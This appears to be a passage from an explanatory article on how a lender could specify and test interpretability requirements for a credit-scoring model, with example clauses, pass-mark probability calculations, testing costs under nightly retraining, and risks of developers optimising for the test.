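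To check this, they rebuilt the model in Microsoft Excel from its records. They removed the empty data points, standardised the input variable and fitted a line. This produced the same function as the original code, so the records were complete enough to reproduce the model.

The exercise also illustrates why a formula alone may not be enough. Suppose the lender predicts risk, in per cent, as

risk = 10 + 4*z*,

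where *z* is the standardised debt share. An officer who has only this formula can't apply it to someone who spends 45 per cent of their income on debt. The record of how the pipeline prepared the data supplies the average debt share, 25 per cent, and the standard deviation, 10 points. The officer can then calculate that *z* is 2 and the risk is 18 per cent.

In the second case, a classifier predicts whether a person has a high income. Vonderhaar and colleagues could not simulate this model directly, so they replaced the requirement to save the function with requirements to save the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would change the output, such as the lower debt share in the lender's letter. They suggest using these changes to map which inputs lead to which prediction. Their illustration has axes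 for age, education and weekly working hours, with predictions of high income inside a sphere and all others outside it.

Real models rarely have such simple boundaries. Two counterfactual explanations show where the prediction changes for two people, but they show little about anyone else. The requirement also doesn't specify how many explanations the pipeline must save, so saving only three would satisfy it.

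The main objection is that complete records show only that engineers can trace a model. The lender could save its training data, preparation steps and all 500 trees, and rebuild the ensemble exactly, without anyone being able to follow how it reached a decision. No users took part in either case, so Vonderhaar and colleagues did not test whether users could understand the interpretations they are meant to receive under the first requirement.

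They answer part of this objection in advance, writing that their approach defines the records that interpretability methods need and does not replace those methods. This is a good reason to keep records, because the lender can't check a letter about last month's decision without last month's model and data. But they also conclude that checking the records verifies the interpretability requirement, when it verifies only that the lender has the materials to explain a decision. Someone still has to check the explanation.

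### Specifying the explanation

The lender could instead write requirements for the explanation itself. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, state that such a requirement must capture who needs an explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it. For the lender, one might read:

> When the system refuses an application, it shall send the applicant, within two working days, a letter of at most 200 words that names one change in the applicant's data that would have led to approval.

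A tester can check the deadline, the length and whether the letter names a change, so this requirement is much easier to test than "the system shall explain its decisions".

Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline of ten properties for wording requirements like this one. They collected candidate properties from eight sources and three interviews with developers, then asked 20 practitioners which were most useful. To make a requirement verifiable, for example, engineers should use times, counts or percentages and avoid words such as "user-friendly". To make it complete, they should state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Each requirement should also cover only one aspect, so the lender should split its sentence into several requirements.

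Six practitioners then tested a tool that drafts requirements with a language model and checks them against the guideline. Each wrote three requirements by hand and three more with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5 per cent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Eighteen software developers then rated how well formulated and how easy to implement the requirements were, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods.

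The participants had the guideline under both conditions, so the experiment is evidence that the tool saves time, but it doesn't show whether the guideline leads to better requirements than no guideline. Even with the tool, one participant wrote a requirement that a mathematics app should provide explanations, such as tooltips and clear error messages, to make its interface easier to understand. The requirement didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when to explain them or how to check the result.

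The guideline also omits two properties that the lender needs: correctness and suitability for the audience. Obaidi and colleagues left them out because nobody can judge either from the text alone, although practitioners often chose correctness as one of the most important properties. This is a sensible limit for a guide to wording, but a perfectly worded requirement can still specify the wrong explanation. The lender's 200-word letter might meet every condition and still lead applicants to believe that a lower debt share guarantees approval next time, even if they have lost their jobs since.

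Obaidi and colleagues also point out that an explanation is not always the best response. Engineers can answer the user directly, add an explanation to the application or change the system so that the question no longer arises. If officers keep asking what "cluster 17" means, the lender might do better to replace it with the number of overdrafts.

### Three levels of testing

The lender has to test an explanation on people to find out whether it works for its readers. In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation by how closely a test resembles actual use.

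| Level | What happens | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do their real task | Officers decide appeals with and without explanations, and auditors count the wrong refusals they correct |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Officers predict what the system will decide after one fact changes |
| Functionally grounded | A program calculates a stand-in for understanding | A script counts the rules in the model |

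An application-grounded test gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive. The lender would have to wait for enough appeals and decide each one independently to know which refusals were wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the system's explanations with those a person gives for the same task, which is a demanding standard. To make this comparison, the lender could have an experienced colleague brief some of the officers on each case.

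Human-grounded tests are cheaper because they take less time and sometimes need no experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. But an explanation that helps people with these simplified tasks may not help them at work. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better than others at correcting its mistakes.

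Functionally grounded tests need no participants, so the lender can repeat them every night. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the type of model is interpretable. A list of permitted models, a limit on the number of rules and a check that records exist all belong at this level. The lender can use such checks to detect changes between tests with people, provided it has run at least one.

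### Can officers predict the system?

A human-grounded clause for the credit officers could be:

> A credit officer shall correctly predict the system's decision in at least 16 of 20 altered cases.

For each case, the officer sees a past application, the system's decision and its explanation. The tester then changes one fact, such as the applicant's rent, and the officer predicts the new decision. The tester runs the altered application through the system to check whether the prediction was correct.

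Someone who guesses at even odds passes with probability

[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576,

or about 0.6 per cent. Here C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 20 answers right.

The calculation assumes that no simple strategy beats guessing, and whether that is true depends on the choice of cases. If the system refuses 16 of the 20 altered applications, an officer who always answers "refuse" will pass. If the change makes no difference in 16 cases, an officer who always repeats the original decision will also pass. The tester can prevent both by including five cases of each kind: approvals that stay approvals, approvals that become refusals, refusals that stay refusals and refusals that become approvals. Each strategy then scores only 10 out of 20.

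Twenty cases are enough to exclude guessing but too few to measure an officer's skill precisely.

| Share of decisions the officer can predict in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

An officer who is right 80 per cent of the time, exactly the pass mark, would fail the test more than a third of the time. The wording "a credit officer" also creates a loophole, because it lets a single pass count. If 100 officers took the test and all guessed, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one would pass, and the lender could present that officer's result as its proof.

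The lender can fix both problems by testing a group. Suppose it draws ten officers at random, gives each a different set of cases and requires at least nine officers to pass. The group passes about 93 per cent of the time if every officer can predict 90 per cent of decisions, but about 7 per cent of the time if every officer can predict 80 per cent.

A control group of officers who have never seen an explanation would make the result easier to interpret. These officers may predict many decisions by asking what they would do themselves. If they score 15 on average and officers with explanations score 16, the explanations have helped very little. The comparison would also give the lender the kind of baseline that the survey respondents said they lacked.

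### What the prediction test leaves out

Officers can predict decisions correctly while misunderstanding the terms on the screen. Suppose the screen shows "stable income: no" and the system refuses almost everyone with that label. Officers will learn the pattern and could score 20 out of 20. But the pipeline might apply the label to anyone whose monthly pay varies by more than a tenth, including a salesperson who has earned commission from the same employer for 15 years. Telling this applicant to find a steadier job would be bad advice. The tester can detect some of these misunderstandings by altering the raw data, such as the monthly payments, instead of the label.

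A good score doesn't prove that the explanation is true, either. If applicants with high debt shares also tend to have missed payments, officers could predict most decisions from the debt share even if the trees relied on the missed payments. They would go wrong on applicants who had only one of the two. The four allowed mistakes could all concern the same small group, such as seasonal workers, so the lender should record which cases officers get wrong as well as how many.

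The test also doesn't involve the applicant or the data engineer, so the lender needs further clauses.

| Clause | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | At least 9 of 10 randomly chosen officers predict the decision in at least 16 of 20 altered cases | Test officers before release |
| Meaning | Given applicants' raw records, at least 9 of 10 officers agree with the pipeline about the features named in explanations in at least 18 of 20 checks | Test officers before release |
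| Fidelity | Every change that a letter says would have led to approval does so in the version that made the decision | Run the system again before sending each letter |
| Pipeline | For any refusal in the past two years, an engineer can reproduce the score and trace each named feature to raw data within an hour | Try ten refusals chosen at random every quarter |
| Applicant | After reading a letter, at least 16 of 20 people without financial training can say what would have changed the decision | Test members of the public before release |

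The meaning clause would expose the problem with "stable income", because officers who looked at the salesperson's bank statements would disagree with the label. It would also exclude "cluster 17", because no officer could work out the group from raw records. For numerical features, the lender must specify how close an answer has to be, such as within one percentage point for the debt share.

A computer can check every letter against the fidelity clause, so the lender doesn't need to test a sample. If the system would still refuse the loan after the change described in a letter, the lender doesn't send that letter.

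The records that Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend make the fidelity and pipeline clauses possible. To satisfy the pipeline clause, the lender has to keep each version of the model and the data it used on the day, and mark every value that the pipeline filled in. An engineer who traced "cluster 17" back to the raw data would then notice the missing income behind it.

None of the five clauses specifies a type of model. The lender may keep its 500-tree model if officers can use the explanations to predict its decisions. If they can't, the lender has a reason to try a scorecard. The clauses also don't cover everything people expect from interpretability. An auditor would still need statistics to check for discrimination, and the lender would need a separate test, with mistakes planted in the system's decisions, to find out whether officers notice them.

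### Who should set the level?

All the pass marks in the table are examples. Someone has to decide whether 16 correct predictions are enough, and people other than the engineers also have an interest in the answer. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Solutions in Public Healthcare* (2021) describes CRISP-ML, a project method for determining what level of interpretability the stakeholders require and then helping the team achieve it. It extends CRISP-DM, a widely used procedure for data analysis projects that dates from the late 1990s and has gaps in how it handles interpretability. Teams had already used CRISP-ML in credit risk, insurance, utilities and sport.

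One argument for such a method is that projects often fail for organisational reasons. The healthcare paper cites estimates that up to 85 per cent of data-science projects miss their goals, and lists poor requirements gathering among the causes. These industry figures cover all kinds of projects, so they don't show how many failures were related to interpretability.

The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the level of interpretability. Even if the lender's stakeholders agree on a "high" level for officers and a "medium" level for auditors, a tester can't check either. But their discussion can establish who the readers are and what they need to do, and the lender can then turn each need into a clause with a pass mark.

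CRISP-ML covers the whole project, and the lender would also benefit from testing in stages. It can check what the features mean as soon as the engineers define them, before they train a model. It can test predictions once it has a candidate model and letters once it has drafts. If officers can't make sense of the spending groups, the engineers will find out before they build anything that depends on those groups.

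### Cost and retraining

If each altered case takes three minutes, ten officers will spend a combined ten hours on the prediction test. That is practical for a new release. If the lender retrains its model every night and repeats the test each time, the testing will take 3,650 hours a year, about the working time of two full-time employees.

The lender can avoid most of this work by keeping the officers' answers and marking them again. Suppose an officer scored 18, and the retrained model decides two of the officer's 20 cases differently. The officer's score for the new model can't be lower than 16. In general,

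new score ≥ old score − number of cases that the new model decides differently.

A program can calculate the exact new scores in seconds. This works as long as officers would still give the same answers, so the lender has to repeat the test if it changes the explanations or the features they name. The lender should also compare each new model with the one officers last saw in a test, instead of the previous night's model. Otherwise tiny changes could add up over a year to a very different system without triggering a new test.

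The fidelity check already runs for every letter, so retraining requires no extra fidelity testing. The meaning test needs repeating only when engineers change how the pipeline computes a feature or add a feature to the explanations.

### Optimising for the test

Once a release depends on a test, developers have a reason to raise the score without improving anyone's understanding. If the altered cases always involve debt or income, developers can show only those two thresholds on the screen. Officers who see the same cases twice may remember the answers. The lender should have someone outside the development team choose the cases, vary which facts change and replace the cases after each use.

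Repeated attempts can also let a poor explanation pass by luck. Suppose the team tests each version of an explanation on one officer, and each officer can predict 70 per cent of decisions. Each version then has a 24 per cent chance of passing. If the team tries five versions and keeps the first one that passes, it has a 74 per cent chance of finding one, even if all five are equally poor. Requiring nine of ten officers to pass makes this very unlikely. The lender can also test the chosen version again on new officers and count only that result.

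Engineers could also pass the test by making the system cruder. A model that refuses everyone with a debt share above 35 per cent and approves everyone else is easy to predict and to explain in a letter, but it would turn away many people who would have repaid. The template by Habibullah and colleagues has a field for conflicting requirements, which the lender should use to link the prediction clause to its accuracy requirement. The same version of the system would then have to pass both tests before release.
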